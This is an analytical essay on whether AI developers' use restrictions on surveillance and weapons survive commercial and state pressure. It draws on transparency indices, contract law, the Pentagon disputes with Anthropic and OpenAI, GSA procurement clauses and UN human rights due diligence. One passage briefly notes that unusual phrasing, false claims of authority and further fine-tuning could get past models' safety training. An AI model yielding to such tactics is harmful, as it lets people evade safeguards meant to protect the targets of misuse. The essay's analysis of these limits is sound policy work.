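# Do AI Developers' Use Restrictions Survive Commercial and State Pressure?

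## What use restrictions promise, and how to tell whether they hold

A use restriction is a rule that forbids an AI developer's customers to use its model for a named purpose. The best-known restrictions cover mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but most concern more ordinary matters such as spam, harassment or medical advice. The companies that write these rules, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, build foundation models, which are large, are trained on broad data, and can be adapted by customers to a very wide range of tasks. A foundation model has no separate surveillance function that the developer could leave out, so the developer sells the whole model with a rule against using it for surveillance.

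Developers choose most of these rules themselves and can change them. That matters when someone with power over the developer wants a rule removed, such as a customer with a large contract, an investor, or a government that can punish the developer as well as buy from it. In early 2026, after Anthropic refused contract language that it thought would breach its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk. This designation shuts a supplier out of certain government procurement. *Anthropic's line in the sand* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB), notes that the US government usually reserves the label for foreign adversaries.

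### Where developers write the rules

Developers state their use restrictions most visibly in an acceptable-use policy, a published list of prohibited uses. Customers accept it along with the terms of service, which makes it binding, and the developer may slow, suspend or ban an account that breaks it. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct prohibitions. Anthropic's policy contained 69, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six.

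Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reproduces the 2025 wording of Anthropic's policy, which includes the heading "Do Not Use for Criminal Justice, Law Enforcement, Censorship or Surveillance Purposes". Another heading forbids helping anyone to make or trade illegal or highly regulated weapons. When Klyman read Google's policy in 2024, it prohibited "tracking or monitoring people without their consent". AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, had a much narrower rule against automatically posting its models' text on any public site where more than 100 people might see it.

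In Klyman's count, only seven of the 30 policies prohibited surveillance and seven prohibited weapons-related content, while 26 prohibited misinformation or disinformation. All 30 prohibited unlawful content, and more than 40 of the 127 categories covered things that may be illegal anyway, such as fraud and child sexual abuse material. No government customer is likely to ask a developer to drop its rule against fraud. The disputes are over uses that the law permits, or that a government believes it permits. A contract clause that allows "all lawful uses" therefore removes the disputed restrictions and leaves the uncontroversial ones in place. IHRB adds that "lawful" is a weak standard for states, because they often interpret the law themselves.

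Large customers may also negotiate contracts that are looser or stricter than the public policy. Anthropic's policy allows the company to sign agreements with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities", provided that Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. According to IHRB, OpenAI first accepted "all lawful use" in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon and then, after a backlash, announced stricter terms that excluded mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

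Outsiders can seldom read such contracts. Klyman points out that the developer and its client know which uses they have agreed on, while regulators and the public have only the published documents. Outsiders face the same uncertainty about cloud companies that resell other firms' models under their own contracts.

A developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, puts its restrictions in the model licence. Meta did this with Llama 2, and more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence by the time of Klyman's study. Once a customer runs the model on its own machines, the developer has few ways to see how the customer uses it. Yet the open developers in the sample prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for the closed ones. Standard licence templates with long lists of prohibited uses explain some of the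 difference. Klyman also suggests that a company takes on little burden by adding a prohibition it has no means of enforcing.

The last category is public principles, which include statements of values, remarks by chief executives and voluntary commitments to governments. They place no contractual duty on customers. Under President Biden, leading developers made a voluntary commitment to the White House to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", but they did not commit to enforcing anything. IHRB admires Anthropic's stand but complains that the company has often presented its ethics as the personal values of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. It urges Anthropic to adopt a formal policy based on the UN Guiding Principles, the 2011 United Nations standard on business and human rights.

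A more cynical account is that developers write use restrictions to protect themselves. Klyman argues that acceptable-use policies shift responsibility, and legal liability, from the developer to the user. Meta's Llama licences even require users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their use of the model. On this account, a restriction that nobody enforces still benefits the company that wrote it. This is probably right about part of the motive, but it does not settle whether a given restriction holds, since a company may write a rule for legal protection and later find that its staff, its users or the press expect it to act on the rule.

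### Four questions

A restriction can fail in several places while still looking intact to outsiders, so it helps to split the question of whether it holds into four.

1. Does the wording stay?
2. Does the developer grant exceptions?
3. Does the customer comply?
4. Does the developer act on a breach when acting costs it something?

Changes in a policy's wording are the easiest to check, because anyone with two dated copies can compare them. Such comparisons reveal deletions like OpenAI's in January 2024, when the company reportedly removed a line against "military and warfare" uses. Exceptions are harder to check because they are written into contracts. A published exception clause shows that exceptions are possible, but not who has one.

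Whether the customer complies depends on facts the customer controls. The developer may have some visibility into how the customer uses the product; otherwise the evidence has to come from journalists, researchers, leaks or courts. Klyman makes the fair point that most users have no wish to do what the policies prohibit, and that private companies tend to obey even a rule nobody polices, because their lawyers dislike the risk. How far this applies to an intelligence agency is doubtful, because an agency can classify its use of the product and has less to fear from a supplier's lawsuit.

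The most important part of the last question is the condition "when acting costs it something". Every developer will ban a spammer with a free account, so the informative cases are those in which the offender pays the developer a great deal or can retaliate.

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. In 2024 a developer publishes a rule that customers may not use its model to track people without their consent. In 2025 it signs a contract with an interior ministry, and a confidential annex permits the ministry to analyse location data in terrorism investigations. The ministry soon goes beyond the annex and uses the model to work out who attended a series of protests. An engineer at the developer notices this in the usage logs and reports it. The ministry provides a sixth of the company's revenue, and its contract is due for renewal. Management asks the ministry for an explanation,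 receives a vague one, and renews the contract. The rule on the website stays the same throughout, so someone who read only the website would think the restriction had held. It passes the test of wording but fails the tests of exceptions, compliance and action.

### What developers disclose

Most public evidence about use restrictions resembles that website. The baseline is a 2023 catalogue of ten leading developers' policies by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), reported in the web version of Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*. All ten companies published their permitted, restricted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced the policy, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it.

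The survey formed part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. In the second edition, of May 2024, several companies explained for the first time how their usage policies worked and how they enforced them. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to about 41. Some of the fall reflects a harder test, with 55 new indicators out of 100, and a different set of companies. But companies had also become less willing to take part. According to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the developers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with 30% in 2025.

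In the 2025 results, companies averaged 69% on acceptable-use policies, compared with 29% on the group of indicators about who uses the models and in what products. Two of the five policy indicators inflate the policy average, because every company earned them for saying who may use its model and for what. The other three cover how the developer enforces the policy, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ between regions. On those, the 13 companies together earned 19 of a possible 39 points. Anthropic earned all three and Meta earned none. The 2023 finding about justifications can't be updated, because the 2025 edition dropped that indicator.

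Developers can also become less open over time. In 2024, OpenAI described enforcing its rules through a mix of human reviewers and automated classifiers, with warnings, temporary suspensions, and bans for repeat offenders. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues found little more about enforcement in the document accompanying OpenAI's o3 model than a remark that the model can refuse to call the image generator when a prompt may violate policy. OpenAI may well have kept enforcing its rules as before, but outsiders had less information with which to check.

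Even a full score would be little evidence that a restriction holds under pressure. The index measures openness, and under its rules a developer earns the point for enforcement statistics even if it reports that it doesn't enforce its policy at all. The 2025 report on Anthropic lists 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. These numbers show that the company monitors use and acts on violations. But they don't distinguish a bulk-registered spam account from a government ministry, and losing a million spam accounts may cost the company less than losing one ministry. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 126,597 child-safety reports to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. This is serious work, but no large customer is asking the company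 to relax that prohibition.

Better disclosure would help most with government contracts. The 2025 index asked each developer for its five largest government contracts, but let it omit any that a confidentiality agreement barred it from acknowledging. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the entry is "Not disclosed". Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups, has since made the reporting of incidents and policy violations one of four practices it tracks across 13 providers, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Tracking this is sensible, but it relies on the same companies volunteering the facts.

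### Why compare AI developers with spyware vendors

AI developers disclose little about exceptions, compliance and costly enforcement, so it makes sense to look at an older industry that made similar promises and has had time to keep or break them. The closest candidate is commercial spyware, software for secretly reading and controlling phones and computers. Private firms sell it, mostly to governments.

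AI developers resemble spyware vendors most closely in their customers. Spyware vendors sell to police forces and intelligence agencies, which keep their targets secret and can invoke national security when anyone asks. The software is dual-use, since it can track a kidnapper or a journalist and nothing in the code distinguishes them. The vendors also had ethics policies. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, published a human rights policy and said that it vetted its buyers. An AI developer that sells to a security agency under a rule against surveillance makes a similar promise to the public, and that promise is similarly hard to check. Spyware companies may also be customers of AI developers, since Klyman observes that some developers' surveillance rules could bar these companies from using their models.

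The comparison is weaker in three respects, and they do not all favour the AI developers.

Because spyware is made to break into devices, its vendor knows roughly what every customer is doing and only has to worry about whose devices they target. A ministry with access to a foundation model might use the same account to translate letters in the morning and sort intercepted messages in the afternoon. AI developers therefore have a harder time knowing what their customers are doing, and the spyware record may make use restrictions look easier to enforce than they are for AI.

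Financially, however, a large AI developer is better placed than a spyware vendor to refuse a state customer. The vendor would have hardly any business left without its state customers, whereas the developer also sells to companies and the general public and could survive the loss of a defence contract. This broad customer base gives the developer less protection if a government can also make it harder for the other customers to buy from it. Microsoft, for example, builds Anthropic's models into products that it supplies to the US military. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Microsoft told a federal court, in a brief that IHRB summarises, that contractors would have to alter existing products at once.

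Unlike spyware, which attacks whichever phone its operator selects, a language model can refuse a request. A developer can train the model to decline certain requests, or put a filter in front of it, so a restriction has some effect even if no manager ever confronts the customer. Klyman calls the rules for this a model behaviour policy, as distinct from an acceptable-use policy, which governs the user. The research he reviews, up to 2024, showed that unusual phrasing and false claims of authority could get past the safeguards, and that customers could weaken a model's safety training by training it further through the developer's own service. A model also can't refuse a misuse it doesn't recognise, and a request to summarise 200 messages and list who knows whom may look the same whether it comes from a company's lawyers or from a political police force.

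## What a written restriction can compel in law

When a customer breaks a use restriction, the developer can usually close the account without asking a court. Contract law governs compensation and orders to stop, and it mostly helps the parties to the contract.

Suppose a private investigator pays for a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own machines, and uses it to work out a woman's daily movements from her photographs. The developer's policy forbids this. The developer may sue because it has a contract with the investigator, but the woman has no contract with either of them. US courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right, and commercial terms often expressly rule it out. She may have a claim under privacy or stalking law, but that claim would not depend on the developer having a policy.

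Only the developer can enforce the restriction in court, and it has hardly any financial reason to do so. Contract damages normally compensate the claimant for its own loss, and the investigator paid for every query. The developer could ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, but closing the account achieves much the same thing more quickly.

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that up to 2024 developers had suspended some accounts but none had sought money or an injunction over a breach of its terms. They point out that good test cases existed. Almost all licences for open image generators such as Stable Diffusion contain terms that would prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent, yet a great many users made such images anyway. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer,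 sued the operators of websites that misused open models in this way. Henderson and Lemley doubt that cost explains the developers' inaction, since some of them are among the largest companies in the world, and suspect instead that the legal case is weak.

### The missing copyright

An ordinary software licence gets its legal force from copyright. Copying a program without permission infringes the owner's copyright, and the licence gives permission on conditions. A user who breaks a condition can lose that permission and become an infringer. The owner can then seek copyright remedies, which are often stronger than contract remedies and are also available against people who never agreed to the licence.

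Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers probably have no copyright in their models' weights or outputs. The weights, the numbers that training produces, may be purely functional, which would put them outside copyright. The outputs have no human author, and several developers disclaim ownership of them or assign it to the user. Without copyright in either, a developer has nothing to license and must rely on contract alone.

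A use restriction enforced as a contract faces preemption, the rule that federal copyright law displaces state law that does the same job. Contract law is state law, so some US courts will not enforce a term that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. Henderson and Lemley expect the federal statutes on digital locks and computer intrusion to give developers limited help. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a customer posts a model's output online, a stranger can use it for a purpose the developer prohibits.

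Henderson and Lemley's argument weakens a rule against surveillance less than it may seem to. A company that sells a service can set conditions on it without owning any copyright, much as a gym can expel a member, and Henderson and Lemley describe the product as little more than access to computing power. Copyright preemption mainly threatens terms that restrict copying, such as the common ban on using a model's output to train a competitor, while a rule against tracking people restricts conduct that copyright law doesn't deal with. Henderson and Lemley accept part of this, since they expect anti-competitive terms to fare worse in court than responsible-use terms.

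Legislators can also back a licence term with a statute. California's AI Transparency Act makes developers require by contract that licensees preserve a system's ability to mark AI-generated content. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Henderson and Lemley think this law relies too heavily on licences. They would prefer statutes that prohibit the bad uses directly, which would bind everyone and would not depend on a company's willingness to sue its customers.

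A use restriction on a hosted model is probably a valid promise between developer and customer, with a weak remedy for breach. Developers of open-weight models are in a worse position because they have no account to close and must rely entirely on the licence.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable-use policy. About 61% carried permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute the work and leaves no room for a list of forbidden purposes. Where a developer publishes both a licence and a policy, the licence may well override the policy. Alibaba, for example, releases its Qwen models, 19% of the sample, under permissive licences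 and has a separate usage policy that neither the licences nor the models' documentation mentions. US courts have been reluctant to hold people to terms they had no real notice of, so a Qwen user who ignores the policy faces little legal risk.

Chae and colleagues want developers to write licences specifically for open-weight models and include the use policy in them, as Meta already does with Llama. Such a licence would fix the conflict and the lack of notice, but it would not create a copyright in the weights, which Chae and colleagues think is unlikely to exist. Without a copyright, an intelligence service that gets a copy of Llama from a third party may not have broken any promise to Meta.

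Klyman suggested that developers add prohibitions freely because an unenforceable one has little downside for them. Among other reforms, *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) proposes penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable terms, which would give developers a reason not to add them.

### How the government buys

Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, writes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, although much of the commentary on Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon treated such limits as new. She adds that a government buying AI often starts from the supplier's own terms. How far a supplier can restrict use depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and what the two sides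 negotiate.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) is the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Its Part 12 covers goods and services that a company already sells on the open market, including most federal AI purchases. The government buys these on commercial terms, so the supplier's acceptable-use policy is the starting point. An agency can ask for wider rights than other customers get, but the supplier must agree and will often want more money. Many agencies get a model by switching on an AI feature, such as Microsoft Copilot, in software they already license, rather than buying the model separately. To change the terms for the AI, they would have to reopen the whole agreement.

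The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies, runs a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule. An agency that orders from the Schedule inherits the master terms and has limited power to change them, so a supplier's negotiation with GSA matters far more than a single negotiation elsewhere. If GSA accepted the supplier's use policy in the master agreement, an agency generally can't override it, but if GSA refused the policy, the supplier has lost the restriction for every agency that orders.

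Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) lets an agency negotiate almost everything, including usage rights, but the process is slow and agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it. The Pentagon has preferred other transaction agreements, which fall outside the FAR and which Congress allows for research, prototypes and some production. It used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. These agreements have few default terms, so whether one includes a use restriction depends on which side needs the deal more. The developer can ask for a restriction, and the Pentagon can demand a clause allowing all lawful uses, as Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth instructed it to do in January 2026.

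A developer may also have no contract with the agency using its model. Instead, an integrator, a contractor that builds the model into a larger system, holds the government contract and has a separate commercial agreement with the developer. Anthropic's Claude reached classified military networks partly this way, through Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that this scatters the restrictions across several contracts with different rights and remedies. The developer may have a strong clause against the integrator but no direct claim against the agency.

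### Disputes with a government customer

Special rules apply when the other party is the US government, even if the restriction is well drafted. The government can normally end a contract at any time, even if the supplier is not at fault (termination for convenience). The supplier generally recovers payment for work done and the costs of winding up, but not the profit it expected from the rest of the contract. The government can also order changes within the contract's scope. The supplier has no matching right to leave a contract that no longer suits it.

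In exchange, contractors get some protection under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers FAR contracts. A contractor can bring a claim to the official in charge of the contract and then appeal to a board or a court, but it must typically keep performing while the claim is pending. This arrangement makes sense for most of what governments buy. A dispute over an invoice shouldn't stop work on a hospital, and if the builder turns out to be right, payment with interest will compensate it.

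The same arrangement works badly for a use restriction. Suppose a developer's contract forbids an agency to use the model to identify protesters, and the developer discovers that the agency is doing so. The agency's contracting officer reads the clause as allowing this. If the developer shuts off the service, it risks being in breach itself, so it files a claim and leaves the service running. Two years later a board agrees with the developer, but the agency has already identified the protesters. The usual remedy is money, and the developer has little loss to prove because the agency has paid its bills throughout.

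Other transaction agreements are not subject to the Contract Disputes Act. The parties may adopt the Act's disputes procedure or write their own, and they have only the termination rights and remedies that the agreement gives them. This could benefit a developer, which might negotiate the right to suspend access as soon as it sees a breach, but it could also leave the developer with weaker rights than a FAR contractor would have. Outsiders can't tell which without reading the agreement.

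Tillipman adds that termination is a poor remedy even where the developer clearly has the right to terminate, because it comes after the improper use has taken place and ends proper uses too. A government might also block it. She cites a Washington Post report that military commanders depended so heavily on Claude that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using it, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement arrived.

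A contractual restriction still has some value, because most agencies have lawyers who would rather not breach a contract, and a clear term gives officials a reason to refuse a prohibited use. But the main legal remedy for a breach is compensation, so a developer that wants to prevent a particular use needs a way to stop it beforehand.

### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon can be tested more closely because the company published part of the wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Department of Defense, appeared on 28 February, the day after the two sides agreed. In it, the company calls its limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions its "red lines". On 2 March, after a user boycott and an open letter signed by hundreds of OpenAI and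 Google employees, the company published an amendment that strengthened the surveillance terms but left the published weapons wording unchanged.

The central grant in the February text is that the Department "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes". Any restriction has to be an exception to that grant, and most of the sentences that follow exclude only what the law already forbids. Tillipman writes in Washington Technology that the published text gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit an otherwise lawful use. Anthropic had asked for that right in two areas.

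A contract clause that repeats existing law gives the company another remedy, even though it adds no new restriction. If the Department searched Americans' messages unconstitutionally, OpenAI generally couldn't sue on their behalf under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. But it could treat the search as a breach of contract and, by its own account, terminate the agreement.

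How much it protects then depends on what the law allows, and Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, gives reasons to doubt that protection. The authorities named in the agreement include the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under one provision of FISA, and relied on the executive order to run programmes that collected data on millions of people. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran such programmes, and OpenAI says its agreement doesn't extend to the NSA, but the programmes show how much surveillance an administration can consider lawful.

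The weapons clause has a similar gap. It bars the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of the three requires it, the clause forbids nothing, and the Department writes its own policy. The ban on other high-stakes decisions covers only those that need a human's approval "under the same authorities". OpenAI's red lines contain no such conditions, so the contract's published wording is weaker than the red lines.

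On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". An agency could claim that following any internal procedure made its monitoring constrained, and that location records bought from a data broker were not private. The March amendment clearly improves on both points by dropping "unconstrained" and mentioning the "procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The company also reports a promise that the Department's intelligence agencies will not use its services without a new agreement.

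The amendment's main sentence begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and provides that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. How much this forbids depends on the opening phrase, which has two possible meanings. It may note that the ban agrees with the law, in which case the ban applies independently of the law. Or it may limit the ban to surveillance that the law already prohibits, in which case the Department can avoid the ban by interpreting the law to permit the surveillance.

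Tillipman thinks the second reading fits the agreement better, since the rest of the published text keeps referring to authorities that the government interprets. But the amendment's express mention of purchased data is an argument for the other reading. The government regards buying data from brokers as lawful, so the mention would have little effect if the ban covered only unlawful surveillance, and courts generally prefer a reading that gives every phrase some effect. OpenAI would have a respectable case, but it would be making it after the surveillance had happened.

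The word "intentionally" creates a larger loophole. US intelligence law has long distinguished surveillance aimed at Americans from the incidental collection of their data during surveillance of others. Laperruque notes that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the military acquired location data on nearly a million Americans, arguably without "intentional" or "deliberate" tracking of any of them. Tillipman makes the same criticism of the drafting, arguing that because the published text doesn't define "domestic surveillance", compliance may depend on how an official describes a task and hardly at all on what the task produces.

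Even the meaning of "surveillance" is uncertain. The government has argued for years that the word covers collecting data but not searching data already collected. Suppose an analyst asks the model to go through purchased location records and list the phones that were near a demonstration. The amendment ought to forbid this, because the task is deliberate, uses commercial data, and is tracking in the ordinary sense of the word. But the Department could reply that it was only querying its own records, and the laws listed in the agreement don't generally define "tracking" or "monitoring". The legal opinion behind that reply might also be secret. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never published why it thinks data purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment.

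OpenAI also maintains that the contract refers to the relevant surveillance and weapons laws "as they exist today", so a later relaxation of those laws would not widen the permitted uses. If this is right, the contract contains a real restriction, because the Department would have to observe the old standard even after Congress or the Pentagon had dropped it.

The published wording only partly supports this claim. One reference, to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, has a date attached, "dtd 25 January 2023". According to Tillipman in Washington Technology, this suggests a fixed version but doesn't settle the matter without a phrase such as "as in effect on" a given day. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of the statutes, which Congress has amended many times. Executive Order 12333, "Department policy" and "applicable DoD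 directives" appear without dates. Even if the text of a law were frozen, a new legal memo could change how an agency interprets it and what the agency thinks it may do.

OpenAI argues that critics put too much weight on the wording. It says that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plan to use the system for it. It also relies on technical safeguards that it controls, a cloud-only service and security-cleared staff, and argues that this combination protects its red lines better than Anthropic's earlier contract did. Tillipman agrees that the safeguards may be the most meaningful protection in the deal, because they could stop a use as it happens. But she asks which provision would prevail if a safeguard blocked something that "all lawful purposes" would permit, a question the published text leaves open.

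She is just as wary of judging the remedies, because OpenAI hasn't said whether the deal is a FAR contract, an other transaction agreement or something else. But she explains persuasively why the Pentagon took this deal after rejecting Anthropic's. Both companies set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Anthropic wanted to decide for itself when a limit applied, while OpenAI's published terms leave most of that decision to the government.

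### The GSA clause and its revisions

OpenAI could at least negotiate its terms, whereas a standard clause that GSA proposed in March 2026 would have set them in advance for suppliers on its Schedule. GSA's draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required the supplier to grant an irrevocable licence for "any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. The AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause would have prevailed over any conflicting commercial terms of the supplier.

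An ordinary acceptable-use policy could hardly have survived the draft's terms, but some restrictions might have. The draft did not require a supplier to retrain its model or alter the weights, so refusals that came from training might have remained even though the supplier would have had to remove a separate policy filter. The parties to an individual order could also have agreed to revise the licence paragraph, so a willing agency could have restored a restriction.

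For about a decade, according to JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts*, GSA had tried to match commercial software terms where the law allowed. The draft departed from that practice. It also made the prime contractor responsible for companies further up the supply chain. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have had to vouch for its AI provider's compliance with every provision, even though its only agreement with that provider was a click-through contract it could not negotiate.

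Industry objected strongly. GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause, and published a new version on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two texts and found that GSA had removed both the "any lawful" licence and the rule against refusals. The new licence was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order (quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*). It covered the model's commercially available features unless the parties specified otherwise.

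This was a substantial retreat, though not a full return to the supplier's terms. The June clause still prevailed over any conflicting commercial agreement. The parties could also no longer revise an order by mutual agreement alone, since any adjustment now needed the contracting officer's written authorisation. Much therefore depends on how an agency describes the work. An order for summarising benefit applications does not allow the agency to monitor protesters, but a supplier that accepts an order for "analysis of location data for public safety" may have agreed to uses that its own policy prohibits.

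GSA issued a further revision that took effect on 19 October, though contracting officers could use it at once. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the revision is a class deviation, a departure from the agency's usual rules that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will's account of the changes since June does not mention a return of the "any lawful" licence or the rule against refusals. But the October clause does take precedence over conflicting supplier policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

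The June draft let the government suspend use of a model until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. The October version expands that power by letting the government suspend use at any time. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that the final text leaves less opportunity for political misuse than the earlier drafts, but still "a little bit of room" for an official to coerce a vendor.

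The clause governs purchases through GSA and does not cancel the Pentagon's instruction to seek all-lawful-uses clauses in its own contracts. On the civilian side, GSA has kept buying from Anthropic, which refused such a clause. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reported on 27 October that federal agencies would get 40% off usage-based prices for Claude with no minimum purchase. Eight months earlier, President Trump had told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

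## Checking customers before a sale: human rights due diligence

A developer has the most control over a risky customer before signing a contract, when it can ask questions, offer a narrower product, or refuse the sale. Once a government agency is using the model, the developer may have to keep supplying it through a long dispute and accept compensation when the dispute ends.

The standard method for making this decision is human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for harm to people that is connected with its business. It comes from the UN *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The Principles apply to every company, whatever its size or industry, even where a government neglects its own duties. They create no new obligations in international law, so ignoring them does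 not in itself break any law.

### The procedure, applied to a police contract

Suppose a national police force asks an AI developer for a hosted model to translate seized documents and summarise tip-offs from the public. Most of the force's detectives work on ordinary crime, but one unit has a record of harassing journalists.

The procedure begins with a public policy commitment, approved by the company's most senior leaders, that states what the company expects of its staff and business partners on human rights. An acceptable-use policy differs because it tells customers how to behave and leaves the developer free to sell to anyone. The commitment should also shape the company's own incentives and lobbying. It will have little effect if the sales staff earn a commission on a police contract and can overrule the people reviewing it.

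The developer then assesses whom the sale could harm, and repeats the assessment as circumstances change. A later report from the United Nations human rights office points out that digital products cause most of their harm when they are used, for example when a state uses one for extrajudicial surveillance. The developer therefore has to ask what each police unit will do with the model. The Principles call for consulting the people at risk or, where that is impossible, independent experts and human rights defenders. Since a developer can't realistically interview the targets of a secret investigation, it can talk to local defence lawyers and press-freedom groups instead.

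If the developer can't deal with every risk at once, it should start with the most severe. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) explains that severity depends on the number of people affected, the gravity of the harm, and whether anyone can put it right. A bad translation in a fraud case may mislead investigators, but a defence lawyer can have it redone. If the model helps the rogue unit identify a journalist's source, the harm may fall on one person and be impossible to undo.

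Privacy International's *Submission to the UN report on the application of the UNGPs* calls on the public authority to carry out its own impact assessment while buying surveillance technology. This is sensible, since the police know how their units work and the developer relies mostly on what the police tell it.

The third step is to act on the findings, which requires someone inside the company with the necessary authority and budget. The developer might refuse the sale, exclude the rogue unit, or supply only the translation tool for six months and keep logs of its use.

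If the sale goes ahead, the developer has to track whether these measures work, using both its own indicators and outside feedback. For a police force, it could regularly review a sample of requests and check them against complaints from local lawyers, provided the contract gives it access to the requests. This would reveal more than a count of suspended accounts, which would show little about any one force.

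The company should also report what it is doing in enough detail for outsiders to judge whether its response is adequate. The Principles protect legitimate commercial confidentiality and the safety of the people involved, but a developer could disclose that the police contract exists, the uses it excludes and the number of reviews without exposing an investigation.

The last step is remedy. A company that has caused or contributed to a harm should help to put it right, and should run or join a complaints procedure that victims can use. Victims may also go to court or to a national contact point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. To use any of these routes, victims must know whom to complain about. If the police identify a journalist's source, the journalist will seldom learn that a language model was involved, let alone which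 company supplied it.

### Involvement, leverage and when to leave

How the company should respond to a harm depends on how it is involved. If it causes the harm through its own conduct, it has to stop that conduct. For example, the developer causes a harm when its staff search users' private conversations and pass them to the police without legal authority.

A company contributes to a harm when its conduct adds to what someone else is doing. The developer would contribute if its engineers tuned the model to rank journalists by their contacts with the opposition. It would then have to stop that work and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. Leverage here means the ability to change the conduct of the party causing the harm.

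A company is directly linked to a harm when a business partner causes it through the company's product and the company has not contributed to it. For example, the rogue unit might feed intercepted messages into the ordinary translation tool, in breach of the contract and without the developer's knowledge. The developer should still try to prevent or reduce the harm, but the Principles don't require it to provide a remedy.

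Developers have an interest in describing themselves as merely linked to a harm. The United Nations text limits this by counting a company's omissions among its activities. A developer that receives credible reports about the unit and renews the contract unchanged has arguably begun to contribute. It may also face greater legal risk, because the usual international test for aiding a crime is whether someone knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on it. OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a paper from the UN human rights office's technology project, says companies should examine and adapt their own business practices as well as influence those of others.

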